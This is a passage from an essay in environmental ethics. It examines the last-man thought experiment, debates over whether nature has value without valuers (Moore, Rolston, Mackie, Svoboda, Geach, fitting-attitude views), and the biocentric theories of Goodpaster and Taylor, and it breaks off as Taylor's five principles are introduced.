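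Participants had also rated statements about the value of nature. The best predictor of condemning the last human was the belief that sentient beings are valuable in themselves, followed by similar beliefs about non-sentient organisms and about nature as a whole. Statements about feeling a bond with nature predicted the answers less well. Lan and colleagues see this as encouraging for sentientism. But one of the two statements about value in itself was that we should consider protecting sentient organisms whether or not this benefits humans. Agreeing with that comes close to condemning the last human, so the correlation is unsurprising. Because the device kills everything, the experiment also cannot show whether people would object if it killed only plants.

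### A judgement formed in a world with a future

Even if nearly everyone condemned the last man, the judgement might not be reliable. People learn to disapprove of destruction in a world where it usually hurts somebody, now or later. They may still disapprove in a story where nobody can be hurt, much as people on a glass floor may feel afraid even though they know it will hold.

One result from Singapore fits this suspicion. The more strongly participants agreed that humans depend on nature in real life, the more strongly they condemned the last human, even though nobody in the story would be left to depend on it. They may still have been thinking of the real world, or people who care about nature may tend to hold both views.

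A related worry is that someone who really was the last person might see things differently. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks that humanity's imminent disappearance would gravely threaten our ability to treat other things as mattering. If he is right, the last man may look at a forest and feel nothing. But despair can distort judgement. A man who has stopped caring about anything might also be indifferent to a dog in pain, though its pain would be just as bad.

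According to Kaarlaakso, Peterson and Sandin question the thought experiment, arguing that the intuition changes when the time, distance or motive in the story changes, although a sound thought experiment should give the same result when only irrelevant details change. Time and distance do seem irrelevant, but motive may matter. In the Singapore experiment, participants still tended to condemn the destruction even though it came some 83 years after the last human acted, so a delay of that length does not seem to remove the intuition.

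These doubts are a reason to treat the judgement as weaker evidence than, say, the judgement that torture is wrong, but they do not show that it is false. Anyone who rejects it because evolution or habit produced it would have to ask how many other moral judgements they should reject for the same reason.

### Can human-centred ethics explain the wrong?

Dead people may still have a claim on the last man. Robert Elliot, in a paper for a 1978 conference, pointed out that some utilitarians think it good to satisfy people's preferences whether or not they live to enjoy the result. On this view, if Routley wanted stands of mountain ash to survive until 2078, his preference is a reason to preserve them even if he has died by then. Likewise, Pister's wish to save the pupfish would be a reason for the last man not to drain Devils Hole.

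Lamb objects that this makes the verdict depend on what people happened to want. The last man has preferences too, and destroying everything would satisfy them. Routley had made a similar point about dingoes. If everyone detests them because of false beliefs about how they behave, exterminating them may be right according to a theory that adds up preferences. To test Elliot's explanation, suppose nobody had ever cared whether forests survived. Someone who still thinks the last man should leave them alone cannot be basing that judgment on the wishes of the dead.

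Another human-centred explanation is that the last man acts wrongly because he destroys things that people who might have existed would need or enjoy if they were there. Routley briefly considered extending the idea of harm in this way but thought it inadequate. Lamb describes it as carrying human chauvinism into possible worlds, and adds that it might require the last man to save much less than an ethic based on intrinsic value would. He would probably have to save a beautiful valley, for instance, but it is not clear that he would have to save every worm in it.

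Peterson and Sandin themselves focus on the man's character. Routley says nothing about what sort of person he is or why he does it, so readers may be reacting to the cruelty or arrogance they imagine. John Passmore and Thomas Hill likewise suggested that the man does wrong by falling short of a human ideal. Attfield reports the usual answer to this view, that there must be some further reason why behaving like a vandal is wrong.

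The character explanation probably accounts for part of the intuition. Participants in Bastian and colleagues' experiment gave an average rating of 3.06 to destroying things like a new table or a roll of banknotes, which would be of no use to anyone. Few people think a banknote matters for its own sake, so some participants may have been disapproving of the destroyer. But the same man destroys the plantation and the old forest, and participants thought destroying the forest was worse. The anthropocentrist can say that destroying an old forest shows a worse character, but then has to explain why. An obvious explanation is that the forest matters more, which the anthropocentrist set out to avoid saying. The alternative is to explain it by an ideal of human life, such as humility, without assuming that forests have value.

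Routley's last people are useful here because they have respectable motives, but the better their motives, the less certain it seems that they do wrong. People who kill the fish in the sea for fun are easy to condemn, but many readers will hesitate if those people are hungry.

### Can destruction be wrong if the thing has no value?

In 1965, eight years before Routley's paper, H. J. McCloskey remarked that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that this would not be a duty *to* the painting. So it can be wrong to destroy something that has no moral standing. It may also be wrong to destroy something that has no final value. For example, if the last man had promised his dying sister not to cut down her rose bush, he would wrong her by breaking his word, even if the bush were worthless in itself.

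The premise that links wrongness to value allows for this, because the promise explains why the act is wrong. The premise is harder to apply to someone who thinks that "do not kill living things without need" is a basic moral rule that does not rest on anything's value. This person can condemn the last man without saying that the world is better with forests in it. But we can still ask why the rule protects trees and not pebbles. If the answer is that people ought to respect something about a tree, the tree has what Bradley calls Kantian value. The last man argument therefore gives more support to the claim that some non-human things deserve respect than to the claim that their existence makes the world better.

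### Changing what the last person destroys

Even if the argument works, it does not show which non-human things have final value. The last man kills animals, and a sentientist can object to this because even a painless death deprives an animal of whatever good experiences it would have had. Testing whether plants also have final value requires a version of the case without animals.

In Attfield's 1981 version, as Kaarlaakso describes it, a nuclear war has killed every other sentient being, and the last man will die within minutes. He can cut down the last elm, which would otherwise save its species from extinction. No sentient life will ever evolve from the elm, but Attfield thinks it would be wrong to fell it. Mary Anne Warren's 1983 version involves two viruses. One has escaped from a laboratory and will kill all animals, including human beings, within weeks. The other is still in the laboratory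 and would kill all plants, but more slowly, so that the last plant would die after the last animal. Warren asks why someone should not release the second virus if they could do it without anybody knowing, since no one would suffer, even from a bad conscience. Anyone who thinks it would be better not to release it seems to believe that plants have some value apart from what they do for animals.

If these judgements are right, sentientism leaves something out, but they do not clearly favour biocentrism over ecocentrism. Attfield's elm is the last of its kind, so people may be objecting to the loss of the species rather than of the tree. A better test for biocentrism is a case in which the last man cuts down, for no reason, one ordinary elm in a forest of thousands. Many people would probably still think he should leave it alone, though with less conviction.

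In another of Attfield's cases, the last man can destroy all the natural materials from which diamonds are made. Attfield sees nothing wrong with doing so and concludes that variety in nature is not valuable in itself. Donald Scherer compares three imaginary planets. He thinks destroying Lifeless would not be wrong in itself, but that most people would judge differently about Flora, where organisms photosynthesise, repair themselves and reproduce, and about Fauna, where they can also move and perceive. Lamb suspects that even ardent environmentalists would find it odd to give intrinsic value to the molten rock inside the Earth.

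The change in our intuition when rocks replace living things is some evidence that the man's character doesn't explain everything, since he could be just as destructive on Lifeless. But intuitions about rocks vary. Moore's beautiful world contained mountains and stars. Someone who would mind the last man levelling a splendid mountain range, but not crushing gravel, may be responding to beauty rather than to life.

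Finally, suppose the last man dies peacefully, having harmed nothing, and an asteroid then wipes out all remaining life. Nobody has acted wrongly or shown a bad character. If this still seems a terrible loss, the reader is judging the value of what is gone, as in Moore's comparison of worlds. If it seems merely something that happens, then the reader was troubled by what the last man did, and the original case supports a duty of respect or an ideal of character instead. Neither experiment included accidental destruction, so they don't show how most people would answer. A person who thinks the asteroid matters a little, and the last man's act matters much more, may be moved by both kinds of concern.

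### Condemning the last man from here and now

Elliot showed that the last man case does not establish that value is objective. Some people think it does, because living things seem to keep their value after the last valuer dies. But on the subjectivist theory Elliot described, a thing can have value when no valuers exist, as long as somebody values it at some time. A person who now values the survival of wild forests can therefore say that the last man would destroy something valuable, and an expressivist can condemn him just as easily. Lamb agrees that a subjectivist needs to count valuers from any time. If valuers had to exist at the same time as the thing they value, then after the man's death a ruined Earth would be no worse than a living one.

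This reply does not help an anthropocentrist, since it grants the forest final value. It also leaves the problem of whose attitude counts. The last man may hate living things as sincerely as other people love them. Lamb notes that a subjectivist can then say the forest is both valuable and vile, or that it is valuable for some people and vile for others. The last man can accept the second answer and still destroy the forest.

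## Could anything be good if no one were there to value it?

When the last man destroys a forest that other people once loved, a subjectivist can say that he destroys something valuable, because those people valued it. Testing whether value needs valuers at all therefore requires imagining a place that nobody ever values. In *Values in Nature*, Partridge and Rolston debate whether there could be value without anyone to notice it. Partridge describes a planet with several moons, a double sun and a corrosive but often clear atmosphere. Its sunrises would be beautiful if anyone saw them, but nobody ever has or will, because nothing can live there. Then an asteroid strikes the planet and permanently clouds its sky. Partridge thinks this is no calamity, because there is no one it could be a calamity for.

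Anyone who thinks the asteroid did destroy something of value believes in objective value. O'Neill distinguishes two versions of this belief. *Weak objectivity* is the view that things can keep their value when no valuers exist. *Strong objectivity* adds that we can say what that value consists in without mentioning valuers. On the dispositional theory of colour, the greenness of grass is objective only in the weak sense, because it consists in how grass would look to an observer. A stone's mass is objective in both senses.

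O'Neill uses a gardening example to argue that some goods are strongly objective. Detergent sprays are "good for greenfly" in the sense that they help a gardener get rid of them, while mild winters are good for greenfly in the sense that they help the insects flourish. What makes greenfly flourish does not depend on what the gardener wants, and a biologist can describe it without mentioning any observer. But this shows only what is good *for* greenfly. A realist who wants to defend the lifeless planet, or even a forest, has to explain what it is for something to be simply good, and not just good for something. Moore and Rolston explain this very differently.

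### Moore's non-natural property

Moore thought goodness is a real property of good things but not one that a scientist could study. He began by asking whether the concept of goodness breaks down into simpler ones, as "vixen" breaks down into "female" and "fox". Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore replied that we can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good, which we could not do if the definition were correct. He thought any definition in purely descriptive terms would fail in this way. For example, if an ecologist says that "good" means "helps an ecosystem to persist", we can still sensibly ask whether it is good that a malarial swamp persists.

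This is known as the open question argument. A well-known objection is that two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. For example, people once sensibly asked whether water was H2O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property even if no definition captures what the word means. The argument is also weaker against definitions that use another evaluative concept.

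Moore concluded that goodness is simple, indefinable and *non-natural*. A thing's goodness still depends on its other properties, so exact copies must be equally good. But on Moore's view, even a complete biological description of a pupfish would not include its goodness.

### Rolston's natural value

Rolston (1994) thinks a good biological description already mentions value. *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value* starts with human beings, who obviously value things, and asks where valuing stops. He thinks a mother bat's behaviour shows that she values the insects she hunts and the pup she returns to nurse, and he thinks the behaviour of lemurs shows that they value things too. Many people who think valuing requires feeling can agree with him about bats, but he then turns to plants.

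A tree feels nothing, but it repairs its wounds, moves water and sugar to where it needs them, and makes tannin that deters grazing animals. Its genes carry the information that directs all this, and without that information it would soon fall apart. Rolston thinks the genes therefore set a standard, because they distinguish the state the tree is in from the state it ought to be in. No such standard applies to a stone. His argument goes roughly like this:

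1. A living thing maintains itself. It repairs damage, resists attack and takes what it needs from its surroundings.
2. In doing so it selects some things and states over others, above all its own survival, guided by information in its genes.
3. To select and defend something in this way is to value it, with or without awareness.
4. So every living thing values its own life for itself, and values such things as water and sunlight as means to it.
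5. Living things did this long before there were any conscious beings.
6. So there was value before there were any conscious beings.

Rolston claims that there are far more valuers than most people suppose, and that few of them know they are valuers. He describes organisms that cannot feel as "holders of value, although not the beholders of value". He does not quite claim that value could exist without valuers.

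### Does a tree value sunlight?

Few people would deny that trees repair themselves and take in what they need, so the argument depends on the third premise. Ordinarily, to value something is to care about it, want it or judge it good, and a tree does none of these. In the exchange with Partridge, Rolston accepts that he is revising the meaning of "valuer" and suggests that anything able to produce or defend values is one. This definition is circular, because we have to know what values are before we can tell which things produce or defend them.

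Rolston has a better defence in the ordinary words people use about plants. If a tree is failing, we ask what is the matter with it. Rolston grants that nothing matters *to* a tree, but he thinks things matter *for* it. We say that a tree benefits from sunlight, and "benefit" is a value word everywhere else. He thinks it would hardly make sense to say this and deny that sunlight is valuable to the tree.

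This seems right about what is *valuable* to a tree but not about what the tree *values*. Vitamin B1, which Rolston mentions, was valuable to people long before anyone had heard of it, because they fell ill without it, but nobody would say that medieval farmers valued it. In the same way, sunlight can be valuable to a tree that does not value it. Rolston can therefore still claim that some things were good for trees before anyone was aware of them, which is close to O'Neill's point about greenfly, but it does not follow that trees were valuers.

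In *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?*, Rolston (1982) considers an opponent who would put biological "value" in scare quotes or call it "biofunction" instead. He objects that this opponent must find no value in any of the steps by which natural selection produced the nervous system, then suddenly find value at the end. But a gradual process can produce something that its early steps lacked, as when a baby learns to talk.

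Partridge worries that self-maintenance is too common to count as valuing. A desert lake with no outlet spreads out as it fills, losing more water to evaporation, and loses less as it shrinks. This tends to keep its level steady, though hardly anyone thinks the lake has an interest in that. Rolston can answer that a lake, unlike a tree, has no genes that store information about the state it should be in. This difference is real, but it does not show that stored information turns self-maintenance into valuing, since a thermostat also stores the temperature it should maintain.

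Hurka (2021) raises a more general difficulty in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, arguing that "good for" either merely describes something or comes down to a claim about what is simply good. If "sunlight is good for the tree" only describes what makes trees thrive, a logger can accept it and still cut the tree down. If it implies that the tree's thriving is itself good, the logger can ask Moore's question of whether that is so. Rolston's position requires that it is, but the biology does not establish this.

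### Mackie's charge of strangeness

In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. If a fish had objective value of this kind, everyone who recognised that value would have a reason to protect the fish, whatever they wanted. The fish's length gives nobody such a reason. People would also need a special faculty to detect this value, since they cannot see or measure it. Mackie thought it more likely that there is no such value, and that people mistake their own attitudes for a feature of the fish. Green counts Mackie's argument among the standard objections to Moore's kind of objective value, and so to any environmental ethic that relies on it.

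Calling the property "non-natural" does not make it less mysterious. In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach complained that nobody had ever coherently explained what a non-natural attribute is. He compared Moore's followers to someone who learns that the number 7 is not a written figure and then insists that it is a non-natural figure.

Rolston has a good answer to the worry about detecting value. People have no sense organ for being alive, or for being a seed, so they have to judge these things by interpreting what they see. Yet these judgements are about the world, and some of them are true. If value is part of biology, people can learn about it in the same way. But the worry about reasons remains, because a gardener can know exactly what benefits greenfly and still have no reason to provide it. The facts that biologists can easily discover do not seem to have the authority that Mackie found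 strange.

A follower of Moore can instead accept that value has this authority but deny that only value has it. A biologist who counts live pupfish in Devils Hole has a reason to believe that the species survives, even if she would rather believe that it is extinct. No instrument detects that reason either. Mackie's defenders may say that she has it only because she wants her beliefs to be true. But if she stopped caring about the truth, the count would still be evidence that the species survives.

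Anthropocentrists gain little from Mackie's argument. If objective value is too strange for a pupfish to have, it is too strange for a person to have. Someone who thinks human happiness is objectively good therefore cannot use the argument against people who say the same about forests.

### Svoboda's two worlds

Svoboda (2011), in *Why there is no Evidence for the Intrinsic Value of Non-humans*, does not claim that objective value is impossible, only that nobody could have evidence of it. Svoboda imagines an investigator called Hubert who explores two natural worlds. In one of them, some non-human things have value that does not depend on any mind. In the other, none do, but the worlds are alike in every other way. Hubert can examine every leaf in both and find nothing to tell him which is which. Svoboda thinks we are in the same position, and argues as follows:

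1. People are justified in believing that non-human things have mind-independent value only if they have evidence of it.
2. This evidence must come either from a faculty of intuition or by inference from what people can observe.
3. People have no such faculty.
4. They cannot infer this value from what they observe, because a world without it could look exactly the same.
5. So people are not justified in believing that non-human things have mind-independent value.

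Moore would have denied that two worlds could differ only in value. As Svoboda notes, Moore held that a thing's goodness follows from its natural properties, so two worlds with the same natural properties must contain the same amount of good. Svoboda replies that the argument requires only that such worlds be logically possible, and that the idea of them involves no contradiction.

That is a very weak requirement, and it would rule out evidence for much else. We can conceive without contradiction of a world just like ours in which dogs yelp and limp but feel nothing, or in which everything, including the fossils, came into existence last week. People still have good evidence that dogs feel pain and that the Earth is old. Evidence can support a belief even when it is logically possible that the belief is false.

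Svoboda could answer that pain explains why a dog yelps, whereas value does not explain anything we observe. Svoboda borrows an example from the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which someone sees children set fire to a cat and judges that it is wrong. The fire and the cat's pain explain what the observer sees, and the observer's psychology explains the judgement, so there seems to be no need to add a property of wrongness. This is a better argument than the one about the two worlds. But it relies on the principle that we should not believe in more than we need to explain what we observe, and that principle doesn't explain any observation either. If we can be justified in accepting it, we can reasonably believe some things that don't explain what we observe.

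Svoboda's argument also works less well against Rolston, its main target, than against Moore. Svoboda treats value as a further property that an organism might lack even if all its observable properties stayed the same. But Rolston often writes as if value were simply the fact that an organism benefits from some things and defends its life. Hubert could observe this fact, and it would hold in both worlds. Svoboda finds it implausible that value is observable, and Hurka's dilemma suggests why, since what Hubert observes may be only what makes trees thrive.

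According to Svoboda, Norton similarly objected that Rolston would have to step outside human experience to know about value apart from human beings. Rolston had given a sensible answer to this kind of worry in 1982. People who say there is a hawk in the spruce are using human eyes and human concepts, but they can still be right about the hawk, which was there before they looked.

The argument applies to people as well as to non-human things. We can just as easily conceive of a world in which people looked and behaved exactly as they do but had no mind-independent value. If the argument succeeds, people have no evidence of their own objective value either. Svoboda does not take the argument to refute theories such as Callicott's, which hold that value comes from valuers.

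### Does value need a conscious valuer?

In a passage Rolston quotes, Norton called it elementary that "valuing always occurs from the viewpoint of a conscious valuer". He was probably right if valuing means caring about something, but it doesn't follow that nothing is *valuable* without a conscious valuer. Measuring a tree's height requires someone to measure it, but the tree has a height before anyone does. Rolston compares the view that value appears only when people do to the belief that nothing in a refrigerator has value until somebody opens the door and the light comes on.

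Partridge does not rely on this slip. He argues that "valuable" expresses a relation, much as "bigger" does. It makes no sense to call a stone bigger but not bigger than anything, and he thinks it makes no more sense to call something valuable when it matters to no one. He accepts that people discover value in nature rather than invent it, but he thinks a being with feelings must be there to discover it. On this view a person may still value a forest for its own sake, so Partridge is not defending anthropocentrism.

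Partridge argues that readers who still care what happens to his planet have imagined themselves there watching the lost sunrises, which the example rules out. He adds that even the question of whether nature has value apart from persons is one that a person asks. But there were storms before there were people, even though only a person can ask whether there were. Readers can also picture the planet without placing themselves on it, just as a woman can picture her grandchildren's lives after her death, and hope that they go well, without imagining that she is alive to see them.

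Partridge uses the example of a gardenia to support the comparison with "bigger". Tom Regan had said that a gardenia with many blossoms is a better gardenia than a stunted one, whatever anyone's interests are. Partridge replies that a plant with fewer blossoms might suit a bee if it made more pollen, or a finch if it made more seeds. He concludes that nothing can be better without a context or beneficiary. If he is right, calling a forest good in itself is a mistake of language, which comes before any question about strange properties or evidence.

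### Geach's test

Geach had already made a similar charge against Moore and supported it with a test. From "this is a red car" one can infer both that it is a car and that it is red. If you see the colour of a distant object, and a colour-blind friend with better eyesight sees that it is a car, together you can work out that it is a red car. You could not work out that it is a *good* car this way, because its being good is not a separate fact that one of you could notice.

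Geach called adjectives like "red" *predicative* and adjectives like "big" *attributive*. A big flea is big for a flea, but it is not a big animal. He thought "good" was always attributive. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a parallel example in which a yellow bird is a yellow animal, because a bird is an animal, but a good singer may not be a good person.

It follows, Geach argued, that nothing is simply good. A thing can only be a good knife, a good stomach or a good something else, and we need to know what kind of thing it is to know what makes it good. When people call Peter good without adding a noun, they usually mean that he is a good man. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether an event is good, because "event" is too empty a word to set a standard. In his example, we can say that Caesar's murder was bad for a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship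 him as a god, but we can't sensibly ask whether it was a good event.

If Geach is right, a biologist can call one fish a good pupfish, perhaps meaning that it is healthy and typical of its species. But nobody can sensibly say that it is good that pupfish exist, unless they mean good for someone or good in some particular way. Cosker-Rowland (2016) describes sceptics of this kind, including Geach and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, as denying that anything simply has final value, so their argument challenges the idea of such value as well as Moore's metaphysics.

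Thomson put the point more broadly than Geach. In her view, whatever is good is good in some way, though not always as a member of a kind. For example, a walk can be good for your health. She took Moore to believe in a single property that all good things share, so that a good toaster is both a toaster and good. In *Simply Good*, Tucker agrees with her that there is no such property but denies that Moore's theory depends on it. If being good in any way were enough, everything would be good. Even a thing that seemed good in no way would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way, and so would be good. Moore himself wrote that "good" stands for several things and that he was interested in only one.

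According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Zimmerman similarly argues that for Moore, to be intrinsically good is to be good in a particular, moral way, not "just plain good". Moore can therefore accept Thomson's claim that all goodness is goodness in some way. Zimmerman also thinks that Geach's test is less straightforward than it looks, and the result does seem to depend on which sense of "good" one tests. For example, an intrinsically good state of mind seems to be both a state of mind and intrinsically good, just as a red car is both a car and red. Danielsson's *On Geach on Good* examines and rejects some of the objections to Geach.

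### The linguistic evidence

Philosophers have since turned to linguistics. In 2015, Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein argued that "good" cannot be predicative, meaning that it cannot work like "red". If it could, they argued, it would be able to do so in sentences such as "this is a good knife", and it cannot. Byrne replies that an adjective can be predicative without passing that test.

Poppy Mankowitz argued in 2024 that the evidence supports Moore, because "good" has two senses. In its non-moral sense, it depends on a kind, a standard or a purpose, and how good a thing must be to count as good varies with context. A good knife for a picnic may be a poor one in a restaurant kitchen. In its moral sense, Mankowitz says, it depends on none of these, and the threshold is fixed. This would explain why a good burglar may not be good in the moral sense. Geach could reply that the burglar is not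 a good *human being*, so this example alone does not decide between Moore and Geach.

Sentences without a suitable noun are harder for Geach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* separates four types:

- Pleasure is good.
- It is good that you came.
- She is good for him.
- That is a good knife.

His account fits the knife best. To extend it to "it is good that the pupfish survived", he would have to supply a noun, but he rejected "event" and "thing" as empty. *The form of good* (2026) examines the theory that all such sentences share one underlying form and finds little reason to accept it. If the sentences do differ in form, we may learn little from good knives about whether it is good that a species survived.

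Geach's examples show that we often need to know what kind of thing something is before we can call it good, but not that we always do. Still, evidence about language can show only that "good" has the sense Moore needed. It cannot show that anything is good in that sense, because a word can have a clear meaning and apply to nothing, as "witch" does.

### What it is fitting to value

Several philosophers, including Franz Brentano, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing, have offered another explanation of intrinsic goodness, now called the *fitting-attitude analysis*. On this view, for something to be good for its own sake is for it to be fitting to value it for its own sake. Similarly, an admirable person is someone it is fitting to admire, even if nobody does. In *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, McShane (2007) takes a similar approach, arguing that claims about intrinsic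 value are claims about a distinctive way in which we have reason to care about something.

On this analysis, a glacier full of hidden crevasses is fearsome even if the climbers crossing it are enjoying themselves, because fear would be a fitting response to it. Similarly, a forest could be worth valuing even if nobody valued it, so the analysis does not treat value as a projection. On Callicott's theory, such a forest would have no value.

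The analysis also avoids adding a mysterious extra property to the forest. The crevasses make the glacier fearsome, and we need not suppose that it also has a separate property of fearsomeness that climbers detect. Similarly, it may be fitting to value a forest because it is ancient, alive or unlike any other. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls this a *buck-passing* account, because our reasons to value a thing come from its other properties rather than from its goodness. Mackie could still ask what fittingness is, since it seems to give us reasons that don't depend on what we want. The analysis does not remove the mystery, but it reduces it to one idea, which we also use when we call a fear unreasonable or a belief unjustified.

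On this analysis, value is objective in the weak sense but not in the strong one. A forest can remain worth valuing when no valuers exist, but we cannot explain what its value is without mentioning the attitude of valuing. The analysis also explains what "good" means when no noun sets the standard, as Geach demanded.

Brand Blanshard, an American philosopher, objected that the analysis reverses the order of explanation. If we ask why it is fitting to value something for its own sake, the natural answer is that it is good. Ewing replied that the thing's ordinary features explain both why it is good and why it is fitting to value it. For example, if someone asks why it is fitting to welcome the end of a toothache, "because it hurt" is a better answer than "because its ending is good".

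In another objection, an evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You have an excellent reason to do so, but he is not good. A defender of the analysis can reply that the threat gives you a reason to *make* yourself value him, if you can, but does not make it fitting to value him. This seems right, though it is hard to say what "fitting" means here without relying on the idea that some things really are good and the demon is not.

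### Egrets that nobody can welcome

The fitting-attitude analysis should be able to handle a world without valuers, since it does not require anyone actually to value anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case, devised by Krister Bykvist, that makes this difficult. Suppose that happiness is good in itself and that the fitting response to it is to welcome it. Then it is good that there are happy egrets. It also seems good that there are happy egrets *and nobody to welcome them*, since the birds are just as happy either way.

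But nobody can welcome that whole state of affairs. If you can welcome only what is actually the case, then welcoming the state would end it, because somebody would be welcoming it. If you only need to *believe* that it is the case, your belief must be false. It is hard to see how an attitude can be fitting if nobody could have it, or could have it only by making a mistake. So the state seems to be good even though it is not fitting to welcome it, which the analysis implies is impossible.

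It would be fitting to welcome the egrets if somebody were there, but that is a different situation. In the last man case, a subjectivist can count the attitudes of people at other times. That doesn't help here, because if somebody today welcomed the egrets' future happiness, the egrets would have a welcomer after all.

A better reply is to use another attitude, such as preference. You can prefer a world of happy egrets with no one to welcome it to a world that contains nothing at all, without believing that the egrets' world exists or that you are in it. Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher, had defended an analysis of this sort, based on the attitude that would be fitting when merely contemplating a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of the analysis can then no longer rely on attitudes such as taking pleasure in what is good, or on responses such as promoting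 it. They might accept that restriction only for states like Bykvist's and keep the other responses for cases in which somebody can have them.

The egrets' happiness matters to the egrets themselves, so a sentientist can agree that their world is better than an empty one. If we replace the egrets with giant sequoias, nothing in that world matters to anybody. We can just as easily prefer the world with trees to a world of bare rock, but the analysis does not show whether that preference is fitting. To show that it is, we would have to identify something about a living tree that makes it worth valuing for its own sake.

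## Living things and the good of their own

Biocentrists think they can identify it. A tree, unlike bare rock, can do well or badly, whether or not anybody cares how it does. Their basic argument is short:

1. Every living thing has a good of its own.
2. Whatever has a good of its own has moral standing.
3. So every living thing has moral standing.

The conclusion follows from the premises. But a plant has no desires or feelings, so it is not obvious what its good could be or why anyone should respect it.

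### What drought does to an oak

A forester who says that drought is bad for oaks may be thinking of the timber, but a botanist usually means that it is bad for the trees themselves. In a drought, their leaves wilt, their roots die back and beetles can attack them more easily, even if nobody owns the trees or has ever seen them.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright proposed a test for which things have a good in the botanist's sense. As O'Neill explains, they are the things we can meaningfully describe as well, ill or thriving. Von Wright called such words biological in a broad sense, and concluded that asking what kinds of being have a good is much the same as asking what kinds have a life. A stone fails the test because we can't meaningfully call it ill, even when it is broken in two.

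O'Neill adds a standard for judging how well a living thing is doing. An organism flourishes if it develops the characteristics normal for its species, in conditions normal for that species. An acorn flourishes if it grows into a broad tree that bears acorns, but not if drought stunts it. O'Neill thinks wholes such as ecosystems can flourish too, but the biocentric argument requires only that individual organisms can.

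O'Neill's standard does not always give a clear answer. Many agaves grow for years, flower once and then die. Flowering is normal for an agave, so one that flowers has flourished by this standard, but one could also say that flowering killed it. What is typical of a species can therefore differ from what benefits one of its members. Such cases make the idea of a plant's good less precise, but they give no reason to doubt that drought is bad for oaks.

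### Goodpaster's case for all life

The American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster gave an early defence of the biocentric conclusion in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), which Attfield reprints. Goodpaster began with Geoffrey Warnock, a British philosopher who had argued that moral standing depends on the capacity to suffer rather than on reason. Goodpaster agreed that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral standing, but he found no good argument that it is necessary.

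Goodpaster also suggested that feeling may be less fundamental than it seems. Pain and pleasure probably evolved because they help animals stay alive. An animal that feels the heat of a fire, for example, can move away before it gets burned. He quotes a scientist who compared pleasure to applause, which is a sign that a performer did the job well but is not the job itself. If feeling exists to serve life, it seems odd to give moral weight to the feeling but not to the life.

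Goodpaster admitted that this proves nothing. It is also not very persuasive, because what a capacity evolved to do does not determine what is valuable about it. Human intelligence presumably also evolved because it helped people survive and have children, but few people think it matters only for that reason.

Goodpaster's distinctions have proved more useful. One is between having moral standing and having *moral significance*, which is how much a being counts when interests conflict. An oak could have moral standing and still count for far less than a dog. He left open whether an oak has rights.

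Goodpaster also distinguished the consideration people owe a being in principle from the consideration they can give it in practice. He used this distinction to answer the objection that nobody could live by a principle of respect for all life, since people have to eat, fight disease and do research. He accepted that people will often have to kill, and he did not expect them to starve. Under the principle, they should be aware of what they are killing and, other things being equal, choose ways of farming, healing and experimenting that destroy less.

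### Taylor's respect for nature

Paul Taylor developed a more demanding theory in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). He saw that the second premise of the biocentric argument is not true by definition, because one can say without contradiction that a thing has a good of its own but no inherent worth, and so no claim to moral consideration. Nor could biologists discover inherent worth by examining an oak. So Taylor argues for it indirectly, by trying to show that people have good reason to adopt an attitude of respect towards wild living things.

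Taylor thinks everyone ought to respect wild living things in this sense, whether or not they love nature, just as everyone ought to respect strangers as well as the people they love. A person with this attitude tries to protect the good of wild organisms for its own sake, counts the fact that an act would protect that good as a reason to do it, and is pleased when the organisms do well and sorry when they do badly.

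To justify the attitude, Taylor describes a way of seeing the world that he calls the *biocentric outlook*. It consists of four beliefs:

- Human beings are members of the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other species.
- Living things depend on one another as parts of a connected system.
- Each organism is a "teleological center of life", which pursues its own good in its own way.
- Human beings are not inherently superior to other living things.

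To illustrate the first belief, Taylor imagines the history of life since the first algae as an American football field 300 feet long. He places the appearance of our species in the last six inches. He adds that people need other living things to survive, while most wild plants and animals would do better if people disappeared.

The third belief explains why individual organisms matter in Taylor's theory. "Teleological" means directed towards an end. An oak grows roots towards water and turns its leaves to the light, which both tend to keep it alive and well. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, describe the idea as *conation*, an innate inclination to continue to exist and to expand and enhance oneself. Taylor does not think trees are conscious, but he thinks people can take a tree's standpoint, in the sense of judging whether events help or harm it.

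Taylor considers the fourth belief the most important. Like Sterba, he thinks people who rank human abilities above those of other animals use standards that suit human life. Others say that humans are superior because only they can act morally. Taylor replies that moral standards do not apply to an oak, so an oak cannot fail to meet them.

Taylor compares the belief that humans have greater worth, whatever their abilities or conduct, to the old belief that a nobleman is worth more than a peasant because of his birth. People in modern democracies have rejected inherited rank among humans, and he sees no better reason to believe in it among species.

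This is a fair reply to anyone who appeals to species membership alone. It is less effective against a sentientist, who thinks that a dog counts for more than an oak because the dog can feel. Taylor answers that many organisms live good lives of their kind without any awareness. An oak is indeed no worse as an oak for feeling nothing, but harm to it may still matter less than harm to a dog.

Also, even if human beings are not superior, living things may not all have equal worth. Taylor concludes that they do because nobody has shown that any species ranks higher than another. But two paintings can be hard to rank without being equally good, and neither has to be good at all. A microbiologist could accept Taylor's first three beliefs, understand in detail how cholera bacteria pursue their good, and still have no respect for the bacteria.

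Taylor argues that the outlook is coherent, that it fits what scientists know, and that a well-informed and unbiased person would accept it, though he does not claim to prove it true. His argument may work best as a challenge to people who believe that every human being has worth regardless of merit. They need to explain where that worth comes from and why an oak lacks it. Korsgaard answers that things can matter *to* people and other animals but not to an oak.

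### A wood, a library and five principles

Taylor (2011), in *Respect for Nature*, a book first published in 1986, works out the theory in detail without claiming that plants or animals have moral rights. It includes five principles for settling conflicts between human beings and wild organisms. They rely on a distinction between *basic* interests, such as life and health, and less important, *non-basic* ones. The principles are roughly as follows:

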